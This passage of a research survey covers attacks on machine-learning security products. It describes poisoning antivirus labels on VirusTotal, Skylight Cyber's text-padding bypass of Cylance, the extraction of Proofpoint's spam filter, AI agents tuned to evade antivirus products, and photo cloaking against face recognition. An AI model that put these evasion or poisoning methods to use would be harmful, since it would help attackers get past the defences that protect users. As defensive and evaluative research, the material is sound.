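*Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), a Reuters investigation published in August 2015, cited two former Kaspersky employees who said the company had secretly tricked competitors into flagging harmless files. The targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The employees said that Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his software. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the story, the campaign had gone on intermittently for more than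 ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013.

They described taking a common piece of software, injecting bad code into it and sending it anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors would flag the doctored file, and if it resembled the original closely enough, they might flag the original too.

Kaspersky (2015) called the allegations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged the 20 files of 2010, which it had publicised at the time, and said it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing a number of false positives. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to exchange information, and Kaspersky said the source was still unclear in 2015.

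The two former employees remained anonymous, and no public evidence has tied Kaspersky to the crafted files. The former employees' description fits the first round that Microsoft saw, but Microsoft had explained that method to the industry two years before, so the match is weak evidence against Kaspersky. Kaspersky had a motive and, as its own demonstration shows, understood how false positives spread, but the same was true of its competitors. Liam O'Murchu of Symantec, which had investigated the attacks, wrote that his company never found out who was responsible and that Kaspersky was not among its suspects.

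Others doubted the story for different reasons. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin, a publication that tests security products, told SecurityWeek that the benefits would be marginal, because a false positive makes headlines only if it breaks Windows or some other major program. He also said that false alarms had been spreading much less over the previous year or two, as companies' automation became more sophisticated. Sharov questioned the timing of the report, which came out as relations between the United States and Russia were worsening. His doubts are somewhat more credible because Kaspersky was his main competitor, though Dr.Web had run a similar test and he had his own reasons to defend the practice.

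### Verdicts as training labels

Developers who take training labels from VirusTotal usually label a file malicious if the number of engines flagging it reaches some threshold. In 2020 Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal. In 50 of them, researchers labeled a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it, and in 104 they looked at the verdicts only once.

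To see how reliable such labels are, the team chose 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal and rescanned them daily with 65 engines for more than a year. The engines' verdicts changed constantly, and more than half of the changes were glitches that soon reversed. Under the one-engine rule, 42 percent of the files would have switched between harmless and malicious during the year. Requiring two engines cut this to 3 percent.

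A higher threshold gives steadier labels, but the engines' votes are not independent. Zhu and colleagues found five groups, containing 16 of the 65 engines, whose members gave almost the same verdicts at the same times. The largest group had six members, including BitDefender, G Data and Emsisoft, and any two of them had nearly identical histories on about 98 percent of the files. A researcher who requires five votes could get all of them from that one group. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such "redundant votes" less weight.

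They also measured which engines tended to follow others. F-Secure, AegisLab, Comodo and Arcabit often changed a verdict within a week after another engine had made the same change. They may have been copying, but the engines could equally have been reacting to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. When the team repeated a shorter version of the study on Android apps, these four became leaders.

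Engines can also make the same mistake independently. Zhu and colleagues produced 80 obfuscated versions of two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting routine. Obfuscation tools scramble code to make it hard to read, and are used both by honest developers to protect their work and by malware authors to avoid detection. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 percent of them. A threshold rule would have needed at least 45 votes for 95 percent of the files it called malicious to be malware, and it would then have caught only about half of the malware in the test. The sample was narrow, with two harmless programs and four kinds of ransomware, but the result supports ESET's point from 2010 that many matching false positives may come from heuristics.

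The engines on VirusTotal differ somewhat from the products that customers run. Zhu and colleagues installed 36 of those products on their own machines, and every one disagreed with its VirusTotal version on some files. Most of the VirusTotal versions caught more malware than the installed products but also raised more false alarms. A classifier trained on VirusTotal verdicts may therefore learn to flag more files than the installed products do.

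### Label spoofing

Whoever made the crafted files of 2013 was testing antivirus companies. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied how such files would affect classifiers that other people train on the companies' verdicts. In the technique, which they call label spoofing, the attacker adds a tiny, well-known piece of malware to a harmless Android app, in a part of the package where it never runs. Antivirus engines recognise the fragment and flag the app. Anyone who then collects malicious apps from VirusTotal will also collect this app and its false label.

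Common research detectors take their features from an app's permissions and program code, not from the part of the package where the attacker hid the fragment. A classifier trained on the app therefore learns from what looks like an ordinary app labeled "malicious".

Lan and colleagues tested the first half of the attack on VirusTotal. They uploaded 160 doctored apps, and engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections out of 62, well above the thresholds most researchers use. The engines also agreed on the malware family, which matched the fragment's, so an attacker can choose the family label an app receives. In one case, a 55-byte fragment was enough for 22 engines to flag a harmless game. As a check, the team unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them. They marked their uploads as research, and VirusTotal agreed to delete them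 afterwards.

For the second half, they worked offline to avoid polluting anyone's data. They took about 40,000 apps, half of them malicious, used four fifths for training, and mislabeled some of the harmless training apps. The table shows the percentage of malware that three detectors still caught when each was set to wrongly flag one harmless app in 100.

| Detector | No poison | 1% of training data | 5% | 10% | 20% |
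|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 92.4 | 91.4 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 57.3 |
| Decision trees | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| Neural network | 90.3 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 56.6 | 46.7 |

At this setting, 1 percent poison lowers performance by at most two points, so Lan and colleagues overstate these results when they write that this amount is enough to deny people the use of a detector. The damage is greater when the detector may raise a false alarm on only one harmless app in 1,000. The neural network's detection rate then falls from 55 to 43 percent, but it varied by about as much between runs. It took 5 to 10 percent poison, or between 1,600 and 3,300 apps, to seriously harm the linear classifier and the neural network. The decision trees held up well throughout, as did two detectors that used other features, which lost between five and seven points even at 20 percent.

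An attack on a single app was much cheaper. The team chose TikTok and added a few slightly different versions of it to the training data, all labelled as malware. These versions surround the real app, so the classifier learns that everything in that small region is malicious and goes on judging other apps as before. Five versions, or 0.015 percent of the training data, had the following effect:

| Detector | TikTok misjudged, at 1 false alarm in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 |
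|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% of runs | 0% |
| Decision trees | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 80% | 60% |
| Random forest, call-sequence features | 100% | 90% |
| Random forest, call-graph features | 100% | 80% |

The setting matters a great deal. A linear classifier at the stricter setting never misjudged TikTok, even with 1,000 planted versions, while the decision trees misjudged it in 80 percent of runs once there were 100 planted versions. Companies that sell to the public have good reason to choose the stricter setting because false alarms annoy customers, and it would also protect some of them from this attack.

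Lan and colleagues tried a defence that compares each training app with its nearest neighbours and discards it if their labels disagree. The planted versions of TikTok are one another's neighbours and all have the same false label, so comparing them reveals no disagreement. Koh and colleagues got poisoned email past outlier tests in much the same way. At the looser setting, with 100 planted versions, the attack still worked in at least 90 percent of runs on every detector. The stricter setting sometimes stopped the attack but badly weakened detection. The detector based on call graphs no longer misclassified TikTok, but its detection rate fell from 63 to 15 percent.

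A company could protect TikTok more easily by keeping a list of trusted publishers and approving any app with a valid digital signature from one of them. The signature proves who published an app, and rebuilding the app destroys it. Like VirusTotal's list of clean files, this would cover famous apps but miss many small ones. The TikTok experiment altered the recorded features directly, so nobody has yet followed a spoofed app from VirusTotal into a working detector. Lan and colleagues also don't assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on such data. The people most exposed are probably researchers and firms that build a detector from public collections and have no analysts to check the labels.

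Most earlier research looked at the opposite error. Of the 15 earlier poisoning attacks on malware detectors that Lan and colleagues list, ten aim at wrong verdicts on chosen items, usually to get a particular piece of malware through. Suciu and colleagues' StingRay attack did this with correct labels. A backdoor can too, if the attacker plants the trigger in harmless programs that the engines correctly leave unflagged. Label spoofing works only if the engines are wrong, which an attacker can easily arrange by using a well-known fragment.

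### False votes for real malware

Visitors to VirusTotal can vote on whether a file is harmful and leave comments, and criminals have begun to use these features too. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* (June 2026) describes a campaign that offered cryptocurrency traders and online gamblers malware disguised as free tools for beating the market or predicting the next result. The malware replaced any cryptocurrency wallet address copied to the clipboard with one of the thieves' own, so victims who pasted the address sent their money to the thieves.

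Fake accounts promoted the tools on several sites. On GitHub, where programmers share code, they gave stars to the criminals' projects. SourceForge, a similar site, recorded 44,485 downloads, of which 37,460 appeared to come from Android devices, although the criminals offered only Windows and Mac versions. On VirusTotal, accounts voted that the malicious files were harmless and commented that they were safe.

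Few antivirus engines detected these files, though Check Point Research says explicitly that the votes did not cause the low detection rates. The votes did make the files look safer, because a cautious user who looked one up would find few warnings and several reassurances. *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) had already listed the belief that an undetected file is safe as a common misreading of the site. Check Point Research also warns that security products may be more likely to let these files through if they take reputation into account, though it names no product that did.

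## Cylance and Proofpoint: security products studied from outside

Suppliers of security software keep their classifiers secret, but customers need the classifiers' outputs, and many also need the program that produces them. In 2019, without help from the suppliers, one team of researchers reverse-engineered an antivirus product made by Cylance, and another trained an imitation of a spam filter made by Proofpoint.

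### The model inside Cylance's antivirus

Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network instead of a list of signatures to detect malware. BlackBerry bought the company in 2018, and BlackBerry (2019) reported that it reached more than 3,400 organisations and 14.5 million devices. The software ran the model on the customer's own machine, so every installation included a copy. Cylance had encrypted the model, but the software had to decrypt it before use, so every installation also included the key.

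Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the small Australian security firm studied the product. Its researchers turned on detailed logging, which revealed each file's score. They then found the component that calculated the score and wrote a short program that called it directly, so they could test any file as often as they liked.

The component first records a program's properties, such as its build date and the text it contains, and compares each with values stored in the model. It checks the build date, for instance, against 3,523 date ranges. Each match raises or lowers some of the entries in a list of 7,000 features. Three multiplications then turn the list into one number:

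score = g(C · g(B · g(A · x)))

Here x is the list of features, A, B and C are tables of weights, and g squeezes each result into a fixed range. The first multiplication reduces 7,000 numbers to 256, the second produces another 256, and the third reduces those to one. The three tables hold about 1.86 million weights, few enough to fit on any office computer. The log showed the result on a scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless.

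A separate list of exceptions could override the score. It had a few dozen entries, each describing a family of programs, and one was named after a popular online game. A file that closely resembled an entry received that entry's verdict. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance had added the list in a hurry to correct the main model's mistakes.

To match that entry, a malicious file would have to imitate the game in thousands of features, some very hard to change. The researchers tried an easier approach, supposing that Cylance had retrained the main model after adding the exception and that the model had learned to treat the game's text as a sign of a harmless program. Many of the 7,000 features depended on text, and a program file can contain text that the program never uses.

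So they bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of text, and added it to a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords. Cylance's product scored the copy −852 before the text was added and 999 afterward.

This is the good word attack used against spam filters, and it worked on a far more elaborate classifier because so much of the score still depended on words. The model stored its words only as hashes, which can't be reversed but can be matched by anyone who guesses the original word. The researchers hashed every piece of the game's text and looked for matches, which cut the text from 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes.

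Their guess about retraining remains unconfirmed. Skylight Cyber later reported that many other games worked just as well, so the model probably favoured text typical of games, or of large commercial programs generally. In that case the exception happened to reveal the weakness but did not cause it.

### How well the Cylance bypass worked

Skylight Cyber tried the method on the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019, and all ten got past Cylance's antivirus. It also tried the method on 384 malicious files from online repositories, with a success rate of over 83 percent according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*. Adding the text several times raised the rate to 88.54 percent, or 340 files.

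BlackBerry's response changed over three days. It first described the problem as an "unvalidated potential bypass" and suggested that the researchers might have misconfigured the product. It then confirmed that attackers could get past the anti-malware component. On 21 July, in *Resolution for BlackBerry Cylance Bypass* (2019), it objected that the bypass was not universal because it affected only one anti-malware component, and only in certain circumstances. Customers also had protections that monitored memory, scripts and attached devices.

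Skylight Cyber called the bypass universal because the same simple change worked on almost any malicious file. By that loose definition, the claim is fairly accurate, even though the bypass failed on 44 of the 384 files. The objection about other protections is more serious, but the researchers also ran some of the altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing stopped them. They did not report which optional protections they had switched on.

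The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* on 1 August 2019. The notice gives a reported success rate of about 85 percent and a rate of 50 percent from Cylance's own tests, but doesn't explain the difference. The difference hardly matters to an attacker. Even at the lower rate, someone with a copy of the product can apply the bypass to ten malicious files, test them, and send only the five or so that pass. The notice likewise concludes that finding a bypass would take little effort at either rate, and that even unsophisticated attackers could do it without rewriting their malware.

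Skylight Cyber had published without warning Cylance. Skylight's chief technology officer, Shahar Zini, told SecurityWeek that the firm regarded the problem as a bypass rather than a software vulnerability, and had never intended to release what an attacker would need. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) called the disclosure completely irresponsible. The criticism gained force on 7 September, when Skylight did release the game's name and the list of text, and reported that the trick still worked on Cylance's home edition.

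### Cylance's repair

BlackBerry added checks for feature tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It applied the fix immediately to scoring done on its own servers and promised new software for customers' machines within days. The shared product was an advantage here because one supplier could repair millions of machines without asking their owners to do anything.

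BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a British testing company, to test the repaired business product. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight Cyber's technique and several others. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), published on 6 September, the product detected every variation. BlackBerry did not say how many files SE Labs had used. Skylight Cyber's report a day later doesn't contradict this result, because it covered the home edition, but it means that some customers were still exposed seven weeks after the disclosure.

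The CERT Coordination Center thought the repair would stop the published text from working and make similar tricks harder to find, but expected other weaknesses to remain. The product still used a neural network, and researchers had repeatedly fooled networks with a similar structure in face recognition and self-driving cars. In its notice, the center therefore inferred that Cylance's remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It acknowledged that an altered program still has to run, and that it knew of no public evidence on whether this makes programs harder to manipulate than pictures. It also expected Skylight Cyber's method of recovering features to work on other security products that use machine learning, and advised developers to keep signatures and fixed rules alongside their models.

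### Copying Proofpoint's spam scores

Proofpoint filters email for companies. Its software wrote spam scores into each message's headers, technical lines that most readers never see. Customers used the scores to check how the filter was working or to sort mail after filtering.

An outsider could also read the scores without a copy of the product or a mailbox at the customer's company. If someone emailed an address that didn't exist and the customer had not set the filter to reject such mail, a server behind the filter could send the message back with its scores attached.

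*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) provides a collection of scored emails and code for training a model to imitate the spam filter. The training is ordinary supervised learning, with the scores from the email headers as labels. Unlike developers who take their labels from VirusTotal, someone copying a spam filter wants to reproduce its mistakes, because those mistakes let spam through.

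An attacker with the copy can see which words improve a message's score, test different wordings in private and send only the finished email. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public register of software flaws, warns that attackers could use this knowledge to get malicious emails delivered. AVID (2023), a database of flaws in AI systems, records that the researchers got past the live filter.

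Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The copied score was only an intermediate result in a spam engine called MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block mail. MLX dealt only with spam, while other parts of the product handled malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient.

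The last argument is the strongest, because a copy trained on scores from one company's mail is little help in predicting a score that depends on who receives the message. Frequent updates are a weaker defence, because a supplier can add rules every five minutes and still leave most of the older ones in place. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses and, if they wished, to remove the scores from the headers, although some customers used those scores.

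| | Cylance | Proofpoint |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers had | The model itself, inside the product | Scores attached to emails |
| What they tested on | The original scoring code | A separate model trained to predict the scores |
| Reliability of a private test | Exact until the next update | Approximate |
| Traces of the research | None outside the researchers' own machines | Test messages on customers' servers |
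| Main repair | Change the model | Stop giving out the scores |

### Single models and layered products

Skylight Cyber believed its approach would work on any product that relied purely on AI. Loeb pointed out that Skylight had not tested any other supplier's product, and thought competitors' products might resist the trick because they depended less on AI. Both could be right, because the added text determines the outcome only if the product has no other way of examining the file.

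Other layers can have similar weaknesses, though. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR monitors the behaviour of running programs. InfoGuard's *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* describes how researchers decrypted the behavioural rules that the company sent to customers' machines. The rules contained broad exceptions, and a program that met one of them escaped about half of the behavioural detections. VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reports that Palo Alto removed the broad exceptions, so that no single trick could disable as many detections, although narrower exceptions may remain.

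Such exceptions spare customers false alarms, but an exception that every customer receives is also one that every attacker can look for.

*PhantomCall* (2026) measured directly how much the extra layers help. Its method alters the structure of malicious Windows programs while trying to preserve what they do, and uses a classifier's scores to choose the changes. The best version got past three research classifiers 85 to 100 percent of the time. Retraining those classifiers on altered programs reduced its success rate to between 26 and 83 percent, which supports the CERT Coordination Center's doubts about repairing only the model.

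The team then scanned 5,029 of the altered files with four antivirus products installed in April 2026. Between 14 and 18 percent got past Bitdefender, Norton and Microsoft Defender, while 74 percent got past ClamAV, a free product that relies on signatures alone. The commercial products examine features that the attack doesn't change, such as the program's text and the system functions it uses. *PhantomCall* also credits their analysis of behaviour, but that can't explain much of the difference, since the team scanned the files without running them.

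Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, found a similar gap with six versions of existing attack tools. They altered 18,750 malicious files that EMBER, an open research classifier from 2018, had detected, and 98 percent then escaped it. Yet most of the ten leading antivirus products they checked through VirusTotal resisted the altered files, and the tools tuned to EMBER did worst against those products. Some less prominent products often failed to detect the files. VirusTotal's engines are again only a rough guide to the products customers run, and Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered programs still worked.

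### Attacks tailored to one product

An attacker who studies a particular commercial product does much better. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of 11 antivirus products, ten of them commercial, using only yes-or-no verdicts. The copies agreed with the originals on 97 percent of files. Cylance and Proofpoint had both exposed numerical scores, but hiding those scores is no longer enough to prevent their successors from being copied.

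Two general-purpose attacks got averages of 9 and 21 percent of malicious files past the real products. Changes tailored to the copy of each product raised the average to 84 percent. Tailored changes also caused false alarms about harmless programs in nine of the 11 products, which is the effect the senders of the crafted files in 2013 had hoped for.

Over seven months, the copies' average agreement with the seven products the team could follow fell only from 97.5 to 95.9 percent, and the tailored files' success rate fell by about seven percentage points. Frequent updates therefore seem to protect antivirus products less than Proofpoint's argument would suggest, though spam rules may change faster than malware signatures.

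Yang and colleagues tested only file scanning, on files of up to one megabyte, and focused on malware that a product recognised by a small number of details. They checked 48 of the altered programs and found that about 8 percent no longer worked. A product might still have caught the working ones once they started running.

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case by setting AI agents against six security products on working Windows machines. The team first ran three unmodified attack programs against each product, and the products blocked 15 of the 18 runs. The agents, running on five inexpensive models, succeeded in 71 of 90 attempts, and 62 of those 71 programs still worked one to four weeks later. The team informed the suppliers.

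| Product | General changes, file scanned (*PhantomCall*) | Tailored changes, file scanned (Yang and colleagues) | AI agents, program running (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 18% | 82% | 15 of 15 |
| Bitdefender | 14% | not tested | 5 of 15 |
| Kaspersky | not tested | 86% | 13 of 15 |
| ClamAV | 74% | 75% | not tested |

The columns come from different tests on different malware, so they can't show exactly how much tailoring adds, but the results are similar where they overlap. *PhantomCall* and Yang and colleagues both tried MalGuise, an older general-purpose attack, on Microsoft Defender, and it succeeded 16 percent of the time in one study and 19 percent in the other.

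In the last column, Yuan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the product failed to stop the program, even if it raised an alert. A company whose staff watch alerts around the clock might have caught some of these programs, but a small firm that relies on automatic blocking would not have.

In 2019, Skylight Cyber needed people who could take a product apart and make an inspired guess about a game. Seven years later, inexpensive AI agents can adapt a program to evade a particular product. No trick in these studies defeats every product, but a program adapted to Microsoft Defender alone may work against a great many users.

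Suppliers could weaken that advantage by making their customers' products less alike. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping several independent sets of detection patterns and choosing among them at random, so that an attacker can't use earlier tests to predict the next scan's result. Proofpoint's separate scoring for each recipient has a similar effect. But a supplier that keeps several sets of patterns must check each one for false alarms, and two customers who submit the same file may get different results.

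## Altered photographs and commercial face recognition

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Its face recognition service identifies strangers by comparing new pictures with that collection. Since 2020, researchers have offered the public free software that protects privacy by poisoning the data such services collect. The software slightly alters a photograph before its owner posts it, so that a service trained on it learns a false version of the owner's face. Police forces and companies often rent the same few services, so fooling one of them could hide a person from all its customers.

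### How a service recognises a face

A face recognition service finds the face in a photograph, straightens it and resizes it to a standard size. A neural network called a feature extractor then turns the face into a list of numbers. Its makers train it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and different lists for different people. The service stores the list, called a template, for every photograph labeled with a name. To identify the person in a new photograph, it computes the list for that face and looks for the most similar template.

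Imagine a service that uses only two numbers per face. A street camera photographs Alice, and the extractor turns the picture into (2, 4).

| Photograph in the database | Template | Distance from the new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, unaltered | (2, 3) | 1 |
| Bob | (5, 8) | 5 |
| Alice, altered | (8, 12) | 10 |
| Carol | (14, 9) | 13 |

The service identifies Alice correctly if its database contains her unaltered photograph. If it contains only the altered one, the nearest template is Bob's, so the service returns Bob's name, or no name if it requires a closer match. But an investigator who requests the two people with the closest templates will still see Alice's name.

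### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, described a program that computes such an alteration, which they call a cloak. For each photograph x, it solves this problem:

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) subject to |δ| < ρ

Here Φ is a feature extractor, x_T is a photograph of someone who looks very different from the user, δ is the cloak, and ρ limits how visible the cloak can be. Fawkes pulls the user's template as far toward the stranger's as that limit allows. The stranger doesn't have to be in the service's database, as long as somebody there is closer to the user's real face than the altered template is. Cloaks worked 68 percent of the time with two people in the database and over 99 percent of the time with more than six.

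The user normally doesn't know which extractor the service uses, and a cloak made for one extractor may barely move the template in another. Shan and colleagues reduced this problem by computing cloaks on extractors they had trained to resist small changes. These cloaks worked at least 95 percent of the time on ordinary research models, but only 64 percent of the time on a model trained much longer than the user's extractor to resist such changes.

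They then tested three commercial services with photographs of one co-author. They uploaded 50 altered photographs under the co-author's name and asked each service to identify 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks prevented recognition every time on Microsoft's Azure Face, 34 percent of the time on Amazon's Rekognition and never on Face++, a Chinese service. Robust cloaks prevented recognition every time on all three.

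The method depends on users altering nearly all the photographs of themselves that a service might collect, but friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of them. In one experiment, protection fell below 39 percent once more than 15 percent of a person's photographs were unaltered.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, thought that the commercial tests of Fawkes had been far too small, and built a stronger tool. LowKey doesn't use a stranger's face. It pushes the template away from the original in several extractors at once, which in simplified form means:

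maximise over x′: average over i of ½(‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x′))‖²) − α · V(x, x′)

Here x′ is the altered photograph, each fᵢ is one of four extractors, G blurs the picture, V measures the visible change, and α sets how heavily that change counts. Including the blurred copy makes the alteration harder to remove by smoothing.

For the Amazon test, the team used photographs of 530 known people and a million pictures of strangers. They altered the stored photographs of 100 of the known people. The Microsoft test left out the strangers. The table shows how often each service recognised those 100 people in new pictures.

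| Service | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 best | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse here than in its designers' test. Shan and colleagues had found that protection is easier when the database contains more people, so the larger database can't explain the difference. The co-author's face may have been unusually easy to hide, or the released program may have made weaker cloaks than the laboratory version.

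LowKey also has limits. In a test with full-size photographs of ten people, Amazon's system listed the right person among its 50 best matches 32.5 percent of the time, even at LowKey's strongest setting. The alteration also adds visible spots and changes skin texture. When Cherepanova and colleagues made it slightly fainter in the main test, the share of searches in which Amazon's 50 best matches included the right person rose from 2.4 to 17.2 percent.

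### The change to Microsoft's service

Janssen and Carton (2021), in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, repeated the Azure test in January 2021, using 101 photographs of one of themselves. They altered 70 with version 0.3.1 of Fawkes, trained the service on those and on the faces of 40 other people, and tested it on the remaining 31. Azure recognised all 31 at every setting, though its average confidence fell from 96.6 percent without cloaks to 79.3 percent with the strongest ones.

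On 28 January, the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had significantly changed its model and seemed to have trained it against the released version of Fawkes. Emily Wenger, who co-led the project, was less sure of the cause. "We don't know what happened," she said in *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a 2021 article. She called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race", and by then her team had released an update that worked against Azure again.

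### Why a later model can undo earlier poison

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) argues that an arms race between face recognition services and people who alter their photographs is impossible, because only the services can respond to the other side's last move. Once a service has copied a photograph, the owner can't change the alteration in that copy, but the service can apply any later model to it. An updated version of Fawkes therefore protects only the photographs that people alter after the update.

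They used a database of 530 people, altered all the stored photographs of one person at a time, and averaged the results over 20 people. In one test, half of a person's photographs had cloaks from Fawkes 0.3 and half had cloaks from the updated version 1.0. When all the photographs had the new cloaks, an extractor called Celeb1M had never recognised the person. With the mixture, it failed only 6 percent of the time, because it could still recognise the person from the photographs with the older cloaks.

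A service can also wait for better extractors. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the three tools against a range of models. Only the model in the last row was trained on altered photographs.

| Feature extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M, VGG-Face, FaceNet, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace | Fails | Fails | Protects |
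| CLIP, adapted to faces | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |
| WebFace, retrained on altered photographs | Fails | Fails | Fails |

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, was trained to match pictures with captions and was never meant for recognising faces. After some extra training on faces, it failed to recognise LowKey users in 16 percent of new pictures, compared with about 8 percent for people in general. Someone could build a new tool to fool CLIP, but photographs altered with that tool would also have to fool later models.

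In the first column, version 0.3 fooled only the extractor it was built to fool, so an ordinary Azure upgrade could have been enough to defeat it. Microsoft may never have trained against Fawkes.

Altered pictures also became less effective against newer models in ordinary image classification, where many models from different dates are available for comparison. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered pictures to fool four classifiers from 2015 or earlier, and those classifiers' accuracy fell from 93 percent to zero, counting a picture as correctly classified if the right label was among the top five guesses. Another model, from December 2015, got 36 percent of the altered pictures right, and one from October 2020 got 86 percent.

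The last row of the table shows what a service can do without waiting. In 2020 Clearview's chief executive suggested using Fawkes to improve the company's model. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's designers, replied in the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition* that this would corrupt the model, because Clearview couldn't tell which photographs were cloaked. But Clearview wouldn't need to find cloaked photographs, because it could download Fawkes and make its own from originals it already had.

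Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with photographs of 265 people, training WebFace to give the original and altered versions similar templates. Before the retraining, WebFace failed to recognise other people who had used the tools 55 to 77 percent of the time. Afterwards it failed no more often with them than with anyone else. A separate detector, trained on pictures of only 25 people, found 99.8 percent of the altered photographs from both tools, with almost no false alarms. Zhao's objection therefore fails for any tool the service can obtain, and a privacy tool has to be easy to obtain.

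Making a model resist alterations can slightly reduce its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which might discourage a service from switching. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by running MagFace first and using the more resistant model only when MagFace found no close match. Fewer than 2 percent of unaltered pictures needed the second model, and overall accuracy did not fall.

Even a perfect alteration would come too late for most people. In the hypothetical database, adding one unaltered photograph of Alice is enough to identify her, however many altered ones she has posted. A service could ignore everything posted since the first of these tools appeared and match new pictures against older ones. Zhao had expected altered photographs to outnumber the old ones eventually, but that would not stop a service that searches for the nearest template, because it needs only one unaltered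 photograph.

The experiments used research models and neatly cropped faces, whereas real collections are messier. Still, the designers of both tools had acknowledged that the tools could be defeated. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were "under no illusion" that Fawkes was future-proof, and Cherepanova and colleagues warned that a specially built system might get around LowKey. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), people had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times by May 2022, when its makers last updated it. If a service has kept any of those users' altered photographs, the alterations must now work against models several years newer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation to protect them.

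### Where the argument applies to other poisoning

Poison that protects privacy may have to work far longer than poison that enables theft. Alice's alteration must hold for as long as anyone might want to identify her, perhaps decades, so a later model that resists it would defeat its purpose. A spammer who corrupts a filter may need only a few days, and retraining the filter a month later can prevent further harm but won't return the money that victims have already lost.

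The defender also has to retrain and to have kept the old data. A mail provider retrains constantly, but someone who downloaded a finished model with a backdoor may have neither the training data nor the money to start again. A face recognition service that had stored only templates could not run a new extractor on them and would have to collect the photographs again, though most would probably still be online.

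The repair is much easier when the defender knows the attacker's method. Fawkes has to be public, which lets defenders study it. Antivirus companies had no such program to study when someone uploaded crafted files to VirusTotal in 2013. A defender can wait for a better model without knowing the method, but can't be sure that the next model will resist the poison.

Finally, the poison must depend on the model misreading something that is really in the data. An altered picture of Alice still shows Alice, and its label is true, so a model that processes faces more as people do will identify her correctly. Label spoofing attaches a false label to a harmless app, and a better model may learn that false label more accurately. The same goes for false reports to Gmail and false statements in text that companies scrape to train language models. A better way of reading the data won't help much in these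 cases, so the defender has to check the labels or the facts.

### Glaze, Nightshade and attempts to remove them

Artists have tried the same defence against image generators. An imitator can fine-tune a general model on one artist's pictures to produce new works in that artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) alters the pictures so the model learns a noticeably different style. *Nightshade* (2023) targets companies that train the general models. A small number of its altered pictures can spoil what a model produces for a particular prompt, and its designers hoped this would encourage companies to license artwork instead of taking it.

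These tools meet the conditions of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument almost perfectly, because the programs are public and artists can't recall a picture once somebody has copied it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple methods, such as enlarging a picture with standard software, greatly weakened the popular protections. In their user study, imitators could easily get around every tool tested.

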